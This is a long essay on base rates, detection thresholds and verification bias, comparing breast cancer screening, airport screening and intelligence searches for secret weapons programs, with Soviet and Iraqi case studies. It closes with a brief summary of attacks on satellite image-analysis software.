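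The list of suspects has also changed faster than the programs probably did. The 2005 edition named six countries as possessing or pursuing biological weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Names Alleged Treaty Violators*. One was Cuba, which US policymakers believed had at least a limited research effort, although the intelligence agencies "unanimously held that it was unclear" whether Cuba had an offensive program or had ever had one. The 2018 edition covered only Russia's compliance with the convention, and profiles of other countries returned in 2019, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019). Someone who used these lists as data would conclude that most programs had ended by 2018 and then restarted.

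We also can't conclude much from a country's absence from the public report. In February 2026, Under Secretary DiNanno accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon in June 2020. The 2025 report had mentioned no such test, according to The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis by the Polish institute PISM, reports that eleven days after the accusation, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed it.

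Uncertainty about how many states have weapons programs may not matter much for a rough calculation. With the accuracy of Swedish breast screening, 37% of alarms about states would be real if two states had programs, and 54% if all four did. The assumption about accuracy is weaker, because a specificity of 98.5% would mean wrongly suspecting about three of the 184 other states, and no agency could verify that rate without knowing the truth about nearly all of them.

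### When analysts expect to find something

The low-prevalence effect can reverse when targets are common. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes experiments in which people missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms when most images contained a target. Analysts of a country that everyone suspects may be in a similar position, as the CIA's Iraq analysts seem to have been.

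The comparison is imperfect because participants in these experiments learned how common targets were by looking at many images, while analysts usually get their expectations from colleagues, history and briefings. Expectations formed this way may shift analysts' criterion less, or they may shift it more because analysts will seldom see enough confirmed cases to correct a mistaken expectation.

Even if analysts strongly suspect a state of having a weapons program, any one building there is still unlikely to be part of it. In the invented country with 20,000 facilities, a program would have two sites. If an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that the country has a program, a randomly chosen facility has a one-in-a-million chance of being a weapons site. If the analyst is 90% sure, the chance is 90 times higher, at nine in 100,000, but more than 99% of alarms from the software in the example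 would still be false.

The low-prevalence effect could therefore appear even in a suspect country. An analyst who scrolls through thousands of harmless buildings may begin to overlook things, even if firmly convinced that the country has a weapons program. The same analyst may then be too quick to see a weapons laboratory in the one building a colleague has singled out. Agencies would need different precautions for searching many buildings and for judging one that has already been flagged.

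Software also changes the base rate. At 10 sites per 100,000, the software in the example would pass on 1,508 facilities, including eight weapons sites. The base rate among those facilities is 0.5%, more than 50 times the original rate but still slightly lower than the rate of breast cancer in ordinary screening. An analyst who looked only at alarms would find targets about as rarely as a radiologist does without any software, and Wolfe thinks that rarity may cause about half of the misses in breast screening. Filtering of this quality would therefore probably not remove the low-prevalence effect. For half of the alarms to be real, as in many laboratory experiments, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 12,400 harmless facilities.

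Two of the facilities the software clears would be weapons sites, or about one in 50,000. Those two may also be harder to recognize than the eight it flags. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a product for mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening did not find and which were diagnosed later, the share stayed at about 45%. Some of those cancers may not have been visible at screening, so no software could have flagged them. Still, the update mainly improved the scores of cancers radiologists were already finding. Software trained on known weapons sites might likewise get better at flagging familiar designs while still clearing unfamiliar ones.

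### Where to set the alarm

Developers can make software miss fewer targets by letting it raise more false alarms. Gastelum and colleagues at Sandia recommend this for nuclear safeguards because users notice false alarms more easily than missed targets. They also expect analysts to consult colleagues, who can help them dismiss a false alarm. But they acknowledge that too many false alarms make users stop paying attention, and that developers should consider how rare the targets are.

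To see what this advice would mean for rare targets, suppose a developer makes the software more lenient, raising its sensitivity from 80.5% to 90% and the share of harmless cases it flags from 1.5% to 5%. These numbers are invented. The table shows what the change adds per 100,000 cases.

| Targets per 100,000 cases | Extra hits | Extra false alarms | Extra false alarms for each extra hit |
|---|---|---|---|
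| 60,000 (as in most of Sandia's letter experiments) | 5,700 | 1,400 | 0.25 |
| 600 (breast cancer) | 57 | 3,479 | 61 |
| 10 (weapons sites) | 0.95 | 3,500 | about 3,700 |
| 1 (weapons site) | 0.095 | 3,500 | about 37,000 |

Whether 3,700 false alarms are too many depends on how long it takes to dismiss one. At the ten seconds that Sandia's radar analysts took for a pair of images, finding one more weapons site would take about ten hours of work, which is well worth it. If each alarm takes a day to check using trade records and closer images, it would take one analyst about 17 years. So the advice is good for objects that analysts can recognize at a glance, but probably bad for buildings whose purpose is unclear. An agency also cannot count on colleagues to dismiss the false alarms, as the case of Iraq's aluminum tubes shows.

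The last column also shows how bad a miss has to be, compared with a false alarm, for the lenient setting to be worthwhile. At 10 sites per 100,000, it has to be more than 3,700 times as bad. There is a general rule behind this. Flagging a case makes sense if the chance that it is a target, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceeds the chance that it is harmless, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, this means that the software should flag a case if the likelihood ratio of its evidence is higher than:

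[(1 − base rate) ÷ base rate] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

The next table gives this threshold for several base rates and costs. The threshold applies to the weakest case the software should still flag, whereas the earlier figure of 54 is an average over strong and weak alarms.

| Targets per 100,000 cases | Miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm | Miss 1,000 times as bad | Miss 10,000 times as bad |
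|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

A threshold below 1 means flagging some cases that look more like harmless ones than like targets. If a missed cancer were 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, clinics should recall many women whose mammograms look fairly normal. The Swedish and German programs don't do this, so their decisions imply that a missed cancer is less than 1,000 times as bad.

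No single ratio fits weapons analysis, because the consequences of a false alarm grow more serious at each stage. A false alarm leads first to a second look at an image, then perhaps to a week of research, and finally to an inspection or a public accusation. An agency could reasonably use a low threshold for the second look and a very high one for the accusation. It would be a mistake to set the software's threshold as if every alarm led straight to an accusation, or to accuse a government on evidence that met only the threshold for a second look.

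A miss may also do less harm if there will soon be another chance to find the target. A satellite can photograph a site again the next month, whereas women in breast screening often wait about two years for their next examination. But software that misses a building in May will probably miss it in June for the same reason, so frequent images help less than they would if misses were independent.

The agency still has to choose a threshold without knowing the base rate, but it can work out which base rates would justify a particular setting. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the lenient setting in the example is worthwhile only if more than about 37 in 100,000 facilities are weapons sites. That would be more than seven sites among the invented country's 20,000 facilities. Experts on the country could have an informed opinion about whether more than seven is plausible, even if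 none of them knew the actual number.

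## How readers and analysts learn whether they were right

A breast screening program can estimate its sensitivity because many of the cancers it misses are diagnosed within a few years. Airports learn of very few of the weapons they miss, and an intelligence agency may never learn of a weapons program it missed. Without that knowledge, it is hard to train software or analysts to find weapons programs, or to measure how well they do it.

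### Biopsies and interval cancers

Biopsies resolve most alarms in breast screening. To learn about misses, programs count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next examination is due. The English guidance *Breast screening*, updated in 2024, reports that screening finds cancer in about 9 of every 1,000 women and that about 3 more have an interval cancer. Sensitivity is therefore 9 in 12, or 75%. A clinic that knew only its biopsy results would count no misses and calculate a sensitivity of 100%, however many cancers its readers missed.

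About 80% of interval cancers were not visible on the earlier mammogram, and another 13% were so subtle that most readers would have overlooked them. If only the remaining 7%, which most readers would have caught, count as misses, sensitivity rises from 75% to about 98%. The lower figure measures how well screening catches cancer, and the higher one measures how well readers interpret what the images show. An intelligence agency would also want to know whether it missed a site because the site was underground or because an analyst overlooked visible signs of it.

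To sort interval cancers into these groups, at least two reviewers independently read the old mammograms before they see the images from the diagnosis. They know the woman later had cancer, but not where to look. Inquiries into intelligence failures rarely have even this protection against hindsight, because everyone involved already knows the answer.

The guidance recommends these reviews as training because readers who study subtle cases get better at detecting small cancers. But someone who reads the mammograms of 5,000 women a year can expect only about 15 interval cancers among them, of which one is a clear miss and two are subtle.

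Germany has had trouble counting its interval cancers. Data protection law is strict, the country has 11 separate cancer registries, and the association that runs the screening program has no figures on interval cancers. Heinze, Czwikla and colleagues (2023), in *German mammography screening program*, used insurance records of almost two million examinations instead. They counted a cancer as found by screening if doctors had billed for the case conference that follows a biopsy in the program, and as an interval cancer otherwise. They found 10,916 screen-detected cancers and 4,158 interval cancers, and estimated sensitivity at about 70% to 72%.

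Even good records take years to complete. The last women joined the Swedish MASAI trial in December 2022, but Gommers and colleagues did not publish the number of interval cancers until January 2026.

A biopsy also can't show whether a cancer would ever have harmed the woman. *Estimation of Breast Cancer Overdiagnosis* (2022) calculates that 15.4% of the cancers found by screening US women every two years from age 50 to 74 would never have caused symptoms (uncertainty range 9.4% to 26.5%). In most of these cases, the woman would have died of something else first. Nobody can tell directly which cancers these are, and earlier estimates cited in *ESR Essentials*, a set of European recommendations on breast screening, range from 0 to 50%. Similarly, an agency that exposes a small weapons research effort will count the discovery as a success even if the government would soon have dropped the project.

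### When people check only the alarms

Verification bias is the error caused by checking flagged cases more often than unflagged ones. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate it with 500 invented patients scanned for cancer.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
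| Biopsies that found cancer | 50 | 5 |

The biopsies found 55 cancers, and the scan had flagged 50 of them, which suggests a sensitivity of 91%. But only 40 of the 400 patients with a normal scan had a biopsy. If the other 360 had cancer as often as those 40, the scan missed 50 cancers, not 5. The same correction for patients with abnormal scans raises the number of cancers it flagged from 50 to about 67. Sensitivity is then 67 in 117, or 57%.

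This correction depends heavily on a few patients. The corrected sensitivity would have been 87% if the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which only 10% had the definitive test. After correction, its estimate of accuracy was about as imprecise as one from a study of 100 people who all had the test.

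### Bags that nobody opens

When an airport screener rejects a bag, a hand search usually shows whether the screener was right, but nobody opens the bags that pass. Passengers who find a forgotten knife in their luggage after landing have little reason to report it, so airports have no equivalent of mammography's count of interval cancers.

Investigators covertly test airport screeners by posing as passengers and carrying fake weapons. US officers failed 67 of 70 such tests in 2015, according to officials quoted in ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures*. Fortune (2017) reported a failure rate of around 80%, also from an unnamed source. Both figures were leaked, and the public version of *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), omits the test results.

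The failure rates are for whole checkpoints. In one of the 2015 tests, an investigator set off a metal detector, and officers then patted him down without finding the fake explosive taped to his back. Better reading of X-ray images would not have prevented that failure. The rates also apply to testers who were trying to beat the system, and passengers who forget they are carrying a weapon may be easier to catch. The tests don't measure how many real weapons get onto planes, because that depends on how many people try to carry one.

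Airports have not made full use of the tests either. GAO found that the Transportation Security Administration had made only limited efforts to analyze the results. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary criticized the agency's own testing program for not being independent.

### Sites that nobody inspects

International inspectors regularly visit the nuclear facilities that states declare. But if an analyst decides that a warehouse stores pesticide, usually nobody goes to check.

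Random checks of cleared facilities would not help much. In the earlier example with 10 weapons sites among 100,000 facilities, the software flagged eight of the sites and cleared about 98,500 facilities, including the other two. If inspectors could visit 1,000 of the cleared facilities, chosen at random, they would have about a 2% chance of finding a weapons site. Finding none would be compatible with almost 300 missed sites, so the agency would know only that the software's sensitivity was somewhere between about 3% and 100%.

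Inspectors are more likely to visit a cleared site after a defector has named it, but the usual correction for verification bias assumes that only the test result influenced which cases were checked.

An untreated tumor usually grows until the woman or her doctor notices it. A weapons program, by contrast, can begin and end without anyone abroad knowing about it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, but Moscow did not acknowledge its illegal program until 1992. The true size of Iraq's nuclear program became known only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

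The programs we know about are therefore a biased sample. Some were exposed by a war, a defector or a change of government, and programs that lasted longer had more chances to be exposed. If every secret program had a 5% chance of exposure each year, a program that ran for 30 years would have a 79% chance of being exposed, and one that ran for three years would have a 14% chance. If equal numbers of each existed, the known long programs would outnumber the known short ones by more than five to one. Cancer screening has the same problem, since it finds slow-growing cancers more easily than fast-growing ones.

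### China's missile silos

Outsiders can sometimes confirm a discovery quickly. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how researchers without access to secret information found about 320 new silos for nuclear missiles in China. Korda's colleague Hans Kristensen, of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, saw a short video of a military exercise on Chinese state television. He matched it to commercial satellite images and located a training area of about 1,000 square kilometers, where China was building silos under inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts. The domes were meant partly to hide the silos from satellites, but they made the silo fields easier to find. In 2021, Korda and others searched for more domes and within a month found three large fields.

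According to Korda, US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, quickly confirmed the discoveries. It could because silos are large, stay in one place and have few other uses. Other researchers could also check images of the same sites. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, judge that large-scale silo construction is now nearly impossible to conceal. If they are right, analysts can learn something from not finding silos, though they can seldom learn anything from not finding biological laboratories.

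Even here, the images show only that China built silos, not how many hold missiles. Morić and Korda propose that states open silo doors and display warheads for passing satellites, but concede that a satellite could not tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy.

Governments occasionally publish the figures that analysts have estimated. In 2010, Kristensen and Robert S. Norris estimated that the United States had 5,100 nuclear warheads, just before the Obama administration declassified the real number, 5,113. The estimate was impressively close, but the United States publishes budgets and answers freedom of information requests, so we can learn little from it about how accurate similar estimates are for North Korea.

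### Software with few real examples

Developers usually train software on labeled examples, but they have few confirmed secret weapons sites to use. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), lists what people need to build a useful algorithm for a judgment, including a reliably measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change and make the algorithm obsolete. Personal loans are their example of a good use, since a bank has many similar borrowers and learns who repaid. Secret weapons programs arguably meet none of these three requirements.

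Developers can get around the shortage by making synthetic images. They take a three-dimensional computer model of an object, choose its angle, lighting and shadow, and paste it into a real satellite image. Another program may then make the result look more like a photograph. Synthetic images can also help developers decide how sensitive to make the alarm, which leaves the few real pictures free for training.

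The software may learn to recognize pasted-in objects without getting better at finding real ones. Developers can check for this with tugboats or helicopters by testing the software on real photographs. But they have almost no photographs of secret weapons laboratories, so a good score on synthetic images may show only that the software recognizes laboratories that look the way developers imagine them.

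Developers can also build a dataset for a single country. A government that has built one silo field will probably reuse the design, as China did with its domes, so known sites are a fair guide to the next one. But software trained on the domes may be useless in a country that doesn't use them, and perhaps in China too, now that the design is widely known. The software may also learn to flag deserts if most of the confirmed sites in the dataset are in deserts and most of the harmless ones are not.

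### Practice without answers

Analysts also lack known answers. Kahneman mostly studied errors of judgment, and Klein the skill of people such as firefighters, but they agreed on when to trust a professional's intuition. There must be valid cues, meaning signs reliably connected with what happens next, and the professional needs long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced nurses can sense a dangerous infection in a newborn before the blood test comes back, and then learn from the test whether they were right. Intelligence analysts may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, but Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback on long-term ones as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

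They also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which found that photo interpreters had expertise but intelligence analysts performed poorly. This fits the difference between recognizing an object in an image and judging what a government wants it for. An agency might therefore have good reason to trust an experienced analyst who sees a missile silo, but less reason to trust the same analyst's feeling that a vaccine plant is a front for a weapons program.

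People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein mention an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected them. Something similar could happen if an agency accuses a government of hiding a program, the government expels the inspectors in anger, and analysts take the expulsion as proof of the program.

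These conditions apply to intuition, whereas intelligence reports come from deliberate reasoning that colleagues review. But intuition probably influences which explanation an analyst thinks of first, and in Heuer's experience most analysts settle for the first one that seems good enough. Kahneman and Klein add that people become too confident when their evidence is flimsy and redundant, as it is in a file full of dual-use purchases.

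### Canadian analysts who did well

The best evidence against this pessimism comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave each forecast a probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division then determined what had happened, and 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

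An accuracy figure like 94% can be meaningless when events are rare. If two of 186 states have biological weapons programs, someone who always answers "no program" is right 99% of the time. The Canadian forecasts were a fairer test, because the published statistics imply that either about 40% or about 60% of the events happened.

Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score, which is the average of:

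(forecast probability − outcome)²

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The analysts averaged 0.074. They would have averaged 0.240 if they had known only how often such events happen and given that probability every time.

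The forecasts were also well calibrated, which means the probabilities were close to how often the events happened. With perfect calibration, 75% of the events that analysts called 75% likely would happen. The typical error was about 13 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were too cautious and kept their probabilities too close to 50%. When Mandel and Barnes moved the probabilities further from 50%, for example from 75% to 90%, the error fell to about 5 points. They warn other agencies to score their own forecasts before copying this adjustment, since analysts elsewhere may be overconfident.

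The Canadian analysts achieved this without systematic feedback on their accuracy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were careful because they had to defend their judgments to skeptical managers and officials. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up that scored 2,013 forecasts expressed in words such as "likely", found similar skill and no sign that easy topics explained it.

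Agencies may not need formal scores to get good forecasts, at least about politics over the next year or so. Analysts who predict an election or a war will learn the outcome from the news even if nobody keeps score, but those who decide that a building is harmless usually hear nothing more about it.

The study also left out the judgments that most resemble weapons analysis. A quarter of the 3,881 judgments in the reports were explanations, for example of what had probably caused an event, and Mandel and Barnes did not score them. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers had no clear outcome. The judgment that a building is a weapons laboratory is an explanation, and analysts may not learn for decades whether it was right.

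### Which weapons judgments an agency could score

Some judgments about weapons are as easy to score as the Canadian forecasts. The examples here are invented.

| Judgment | What would settle it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| This crate contains valves on the control list | Customs officers open it | Days |
| The new building will have its own power supply by June | More satellite images | Months |
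| The country will test a long-range missile this year | Radar, or an announcement | Within a year |
| This building is a weapons laboratory | An inspection, if the government allows one | Perhaps never |
| The country has no secret weapons program | Access to everything | Probably never |

Agencies could turn some of the harder judgments into forecasts. An analyst who thinks a building is a vaccine plant might estimate the probability that it will ship vaccine within three years. This test is indirect, because a plant that ships vaccine could still contain a weapons laboratory, but it would show the analyst how often such forecasts come true.

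The forecasts need numbers and dates. Researchers comparing US intelligence reports with a prediction market, in which participants bet on events, had to ask readers what probabilities the reports implied. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on that comparison, points out that the readers' answers correlated strongly with their own opinions, so the comparison may have measured the readers' accuracy more than that of the reports.

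Regular scoring could show an agency which analysts to rely on. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports on a two-year tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. Some people were consistently better than others, and those who had training in probability or worked in teams tended to be more accurate. Skill at forecasting missile tests may not carry over to recognizing hidden laboratories, however. Kahneman and Klein think professionals are usually expert in only some parts of their job and are often overconfident in the others.

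Verification bias could also distort the scores. Agencies follow up alarms far more often than all-clears, so they will sometimes find that an analyst who raises many alarms was wrong, but will almost never discover the mistakes of one who dismisses everything. Scoring only the cases whose outcomes become known would reward the second analyst. To avoid this, an agency could ask for forecasts about both cleared and flagged sites, and order new satellite images of a random sample of each.

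## States that hide and mislead

Tumors don't adapt to the software used to find them, so a screening program that found 80% of cancers last year should find roughly 80% this year, unless the women screened or the machines have changed. Smugglers are less predictable, since some watch how checkpoints work and adjust. But many passengers with a forbidden item have forgotten they have it, and smugglers rarely learn why an officer stopped one bag and passed another.

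A state can study its opponents for decades, learning from treaties, export control lists and public accusations which signs foreign agencies look for. It can employ whole departments to remove those signs or explain them away. Intelligence agencies call this denial and deception. Denial means hiding real activity, and deception means creating a false impression. A government does both when it hides a weapons laboratory and announces a vaccine plant.

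Marrin and Clemente pointed out that some patients deceive too. But a patient who lies about drinking usually acts alone, and the lie doesn't affect the blood test. A government can try to influence the equivalents of the interview, the blood test and the medical records at once.

### How concealment weakens evidence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an indicator appears in 80% of real programs and 10% of innocent cases. Its likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 10, or 8. If concealment lowers the 80% to 40%, the ratio falls to 4. If concealment lowers it to 10%, the ratio is 1 and the indicator is worthless, because it appears equally often in real programs and innocent cases.

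The absence of the indicator is also evidence. Without concealment, 20% of programs and 90% of innocent cases lack it, so the likelihood ratio of its absence is 20 divided by 90, or 0.22. The table shows how both ratios change, and what an analyst who initially thought there was a 10% chance of a program should conclude.

| Programs that show the indicator | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent | Chance of a program if present | Chance of a program if absent |
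|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0.22 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 4 | 0.67 | 31% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.06 | 5.3% | 10.5% |

Partial concealment weakens an all-clear more than it weakens an alarm. In the second row, seeing the indicator still multiplies the odds of a program by 4, but not seeing it divides them by only 1.5, compared with 4.5 in the first row.

The mistake grows with every indicator an analyst checks. Suppose an analyst checks five independent indicators of this kind, finds none of them, and doesn't know that the state has been hiding them. The analyst would use the first row and put the chance of a program at about 1 in 17,000. The correct figure, from the second row, is about 1 in 70.

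Decoys raise an indicator's false-positive rate. Suppose an indicator appears in 80% of real weapons programs and 10% of innocent cases, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 8. If decoys make it appear in 40% of innocent cases, the ratio falls to 2, even though real programs are as visible as before.

A measured sensitivity therefore holds only while the opponent's behavior stays the same. It may also be too high from the start, because the known programs may be the ones that were badly hidden. If half of all programs showed the indicator 80% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the true sensitivity would be 45%. An agency that had discovered only programs of the first kind would measure 80%.

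Hiding usually takes effort, though, and it can create new signs, as it did when China covered its missile silos with conspicuous domes. Large construction is also getting harder to hide. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* describes a company with about 200 satellites that can photograph much of the Earth every day. The company released pictures of collapsed tunnels at a missile base the day after the United States and Israel began their war with Iran. Such pictures can't show what happens inside an ordinary laboratory.

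### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union helped to found the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, a year after its leaders had secretly ordered a new biological weapons program. Smithson, who has visited 16 of the program's facilities and interviewed more than 100 of its scientists, estimates in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025) that about 65,000 people worked in it. Western governments did not accept how serious the program was until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

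Much of the Soviet biological weapons program operated inside Biopreparat, officially a civilian biotechnology organization. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) puts civilian work at not much more than 15% of the activity at any of its sites. But many of the sites did make medicines or veterinary products, so evidence that a site shipped medicine would not have ruled out weapons work there. Few scientists knew everything that went on even in their own institute, which limited what any one informant could reveal.

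Concealment only partly explains the mistake. In 1969, the CIA judged that the Soviet military was skeptical about biological weapons, and that political considerations would weigh heavily against using them first. The United States gave up its own biological weapons that year. Davis writes that Western governments then closed intelligence desks, cut budgets, and came to believe that only the size of a weapon's explosion mattered. Davis calls this "nuclear blindness". In 1979, a senior British official still described any biological threat as nebulous.

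People who think a target is very unlikely tend to demand more evidence, as screeners do, and Western governments dismissed evidence they had. US analysts had aerial images from 1957 of Vozrozhdeniye Island, where the Soviet military tested anthrax, plague and smallpox on animals. A 1965 intelligence report declined to classify the island as a biological test site, partly because analysts expected test grids like those at known American and Soviet proving grounds and did not find them.

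In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military compound in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Within a year, the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four informants, including a physician who had spoken with doctors treating the victims. The victims' symptoms did not fit infection from food. The US government publicly questioned the Soviet explanation in 1982.

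Later in the decade, US reports named at least seven military facilities and concluded that Soviet scientists were trying to alter microbes genetically. They were right, but Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, said that such estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility" because they too often went beyond the evidence. He had a point, since in 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency put the Sverdlovsk release at 10 kilograms of anthrax, about 100 times Smithson's figure. Analysts who were right about the program had apparently exaggerated some details, which gave others a reason to ignore them.

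Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the whole organization, followed in 1992. Even then, a US Army scientist dismissed part of Alibek's account as "sheer fantasy". Closer reading of satellite images would probably not have settled the matter, because it was hard to tell from outside what the buildings of one huge production plant contained.

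### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq's biological weapons program was tiny by comparison, with about 500 people, but it was also well hidden. The 1991 bombing of Iraq became a rough test of the indicators analysts had used to find it. Smithson explains that analysts chose suspected biological sites partly by visible signs such as guard towers, multiple fences and large air-handling systems. United Nations inspectors later learned what many of the sites had been used for.

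| Site | What analysts thought before the war | What inspectors learned |
|---|---|---|
| Salman Pak and Al Taji | Part of the biological program | Basically correct |
| Al Muthanna | Chemical weapons site | Also did biological work |
| Al Hakam | Not identified as a biological site | Built to produce biological weapons |
| Al Daura | Civilian plant | Made botulinum toxin |
| Al Kindi and Al Latifayah | Produced biological agents | Did not |
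| Baby milk plant at Abu Ghraib | Bombed as a suspected site | Not involved |

Five sites had a biological role. Analysts had recognized that role at two of them and had wrongly suspected three sites that had none. The list is too short and incomplete to give a reliable estimate of sensitivity, but this is one of the few cases in which anyone could check indicators of biological weapons against what was inside the buildings. Coalition bombs also hit 19 storage bunkers but none of the places where Iraq had put its filled weapons.

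In 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed its biological weapons before inspectors could see them. It kept equipment and documents so that it could restart the program, and turned Al Hakam into a pesticide factory as a cover. It did not admit until 1995 that it had produced biological agents. Inspectors had Al Hakam destroyed in 1996, and Smithson thinks their work effectively ended the program.

Iraq then had trouble convincing anyone that it had disarmed. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) explains in *Cheater's Dilemma* that further admissions would have made other countries less likely to lift their sanctions, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. According to the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar on this research, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*, Saddam Hussein ordered full cooperation with the inspectors in August 1995, yet Iraqi officials still behaved as if they had something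 to hide.

Evasive behavior is weaker evidence of a secret weapons program when a country has cheated before than when its record is clean. Suppose that 95% of governments with a secret program obstruct inspectors, as do 80% of governments that have given one up but fear the consequences of a full confession. The likelihood ratio between these two groups is only about 1.2. If just 5% of governments that never had a program obstruct inspectors, the ratio between governments with a secret program and those with a clean record is 19. These numbers are invented, but they show how analysts could have correctly concluded that Iraq was concealing something and still misjudged what it was.

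The WMD Commission did not blame analysts for starting from the hypothesis that Iraq still had banned weapons, given Iraq's record, but it objected that this hypothesis had "hardened into a presumption". Some analysts took contradictory information, such as Iraq's explanation of the aluminum tubes, as a sign that Iraq was still hiding its programs.

This reasoning breaks a rule of probability. If finding an indicator makes a program more likely, then failing to find it must make a program less likely, at least slightly. In the first row of the earlier table, 17% of all cases show the indicator and 83% don't. The chance of a program rises to 47% in the first group and falls to 2.4% in the second, and the weighted average is still 10%. An analyst who would become more suspicious whether or not the indicator appears can't learn anything from looking for it.

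Missing evidence can point to a weapons program if an innocent country would probably have produced that evidence. Serguei Popov, a former Soviet weapons scientist, noticed that ex-colleagues in Russia were publishing only a few poor papers, and took this as a sign that the old secrecy had returned. That inference is reasonable if scientists doing similar peaceful work would have published more. But then regular good papers would have to count as evidence against a program.

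Deception also came from outside the Iraqi government. Almost everything US agencies believed about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from a single informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. CIA analysts gave his stories too much weight because they fitted what the analysts already believed. Readers of a series of reports on one topic often could not tell whether several informants agreed or one had repeated himself. If a report has a likelihood ratio of 5, three independent reports have a combined ratio of 125, but three reports from the same informant may still have a combined ratio of only 5.

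A later CIA review found that the prewar analysis relied heavily on untested assumptions and on information from before the inspectors left in late 1998.

Better reasoning could have made analysts much less sure that Iraq was still armed, but it could hardly have made them sure that Iraq had disarmed. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of the decisions to end the weapons programs, and the commission accepted that doubts would have remained even if one of them had talked.

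The Soviet and Iraqi cases seem to call for opposite corrections. After the surprises of 1989 and 1991, agencies naturally became more suspicious, and this contributed to the mistake of 2002. The Soviet Union had made a similar mistake about the United States. According to Davis, it did not believe the Americans would be foolish enough to give up their biological weapons, so it regarded the 1972 convention as worthless. Telling analysts to be more suspicious, or less, only exchanges one error for the other. They would gain more from asking how often an innocent country in the same position would behave the same way.

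### Attacks on image-analysis software

When agencies use software to search satellite images, the software becomes a new target for states to study and attack. In *The emerging AI battlespace*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Jingjie He (2026) describes arms control as a game between hiders and seekers in which AI can help both. He divides attacks on the software into four categories.

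In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples from which the software learns, so that it gives wrong answers later. In model evasion, the attacker alters the software's inputs rather than the software itself, sometimes too slightly for people to notice. Data inference means working out what was in the training data. Model extraction means building a copy of the software by studying its responses to many queries.

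The first two categories make the software give wrong answers, and the other two reveal secrets. A state that obtained an agency's training images could learn which of its sites the agency already knows about. A state that obtained a copy of the software could learn which kinds of site the agency tends to miss, and the agency might never learn that the copy exists.

An agency might not notice a successful evasion attack either. In the earlier example with 100,000 facilities, the software raised 1,508 alarms, eight of them for real weapons sites. If attacks hid four of those sites, it would raise 1,504. Tests on ordinary images wouldn't reveal the problem, since the software would be as accurate on those as before.

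Jingjie He also warns that decoys could overwhelm the system with false alarms, particularly when it tracks moving objects. For fixed sites, a few decoys would make little difference to the first search, because 100 extra false alarms hardly matter among 1,500. They could do more harm once analysts have narrowed the search. If ten sites remain, one of them real, adding ten convincing decoys would halve the chance that any given site on the list is the right one.

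The article recommends defenses in five areas, including strict control over who can access the data and models, software that is harder to fool, and better monitoring. These are sensible, but it is hard to tell how urgent they are because, as Jingjie He concedes, the security implications of such camouflage for satellite work still need thorough investigation. The article also argues that AI deserves skepticism because it does not reason as people do, and cites studies of language models from 2023 and 2024. Language models reason much better now, but that does not by itself protect image software from someone trying to fool it.

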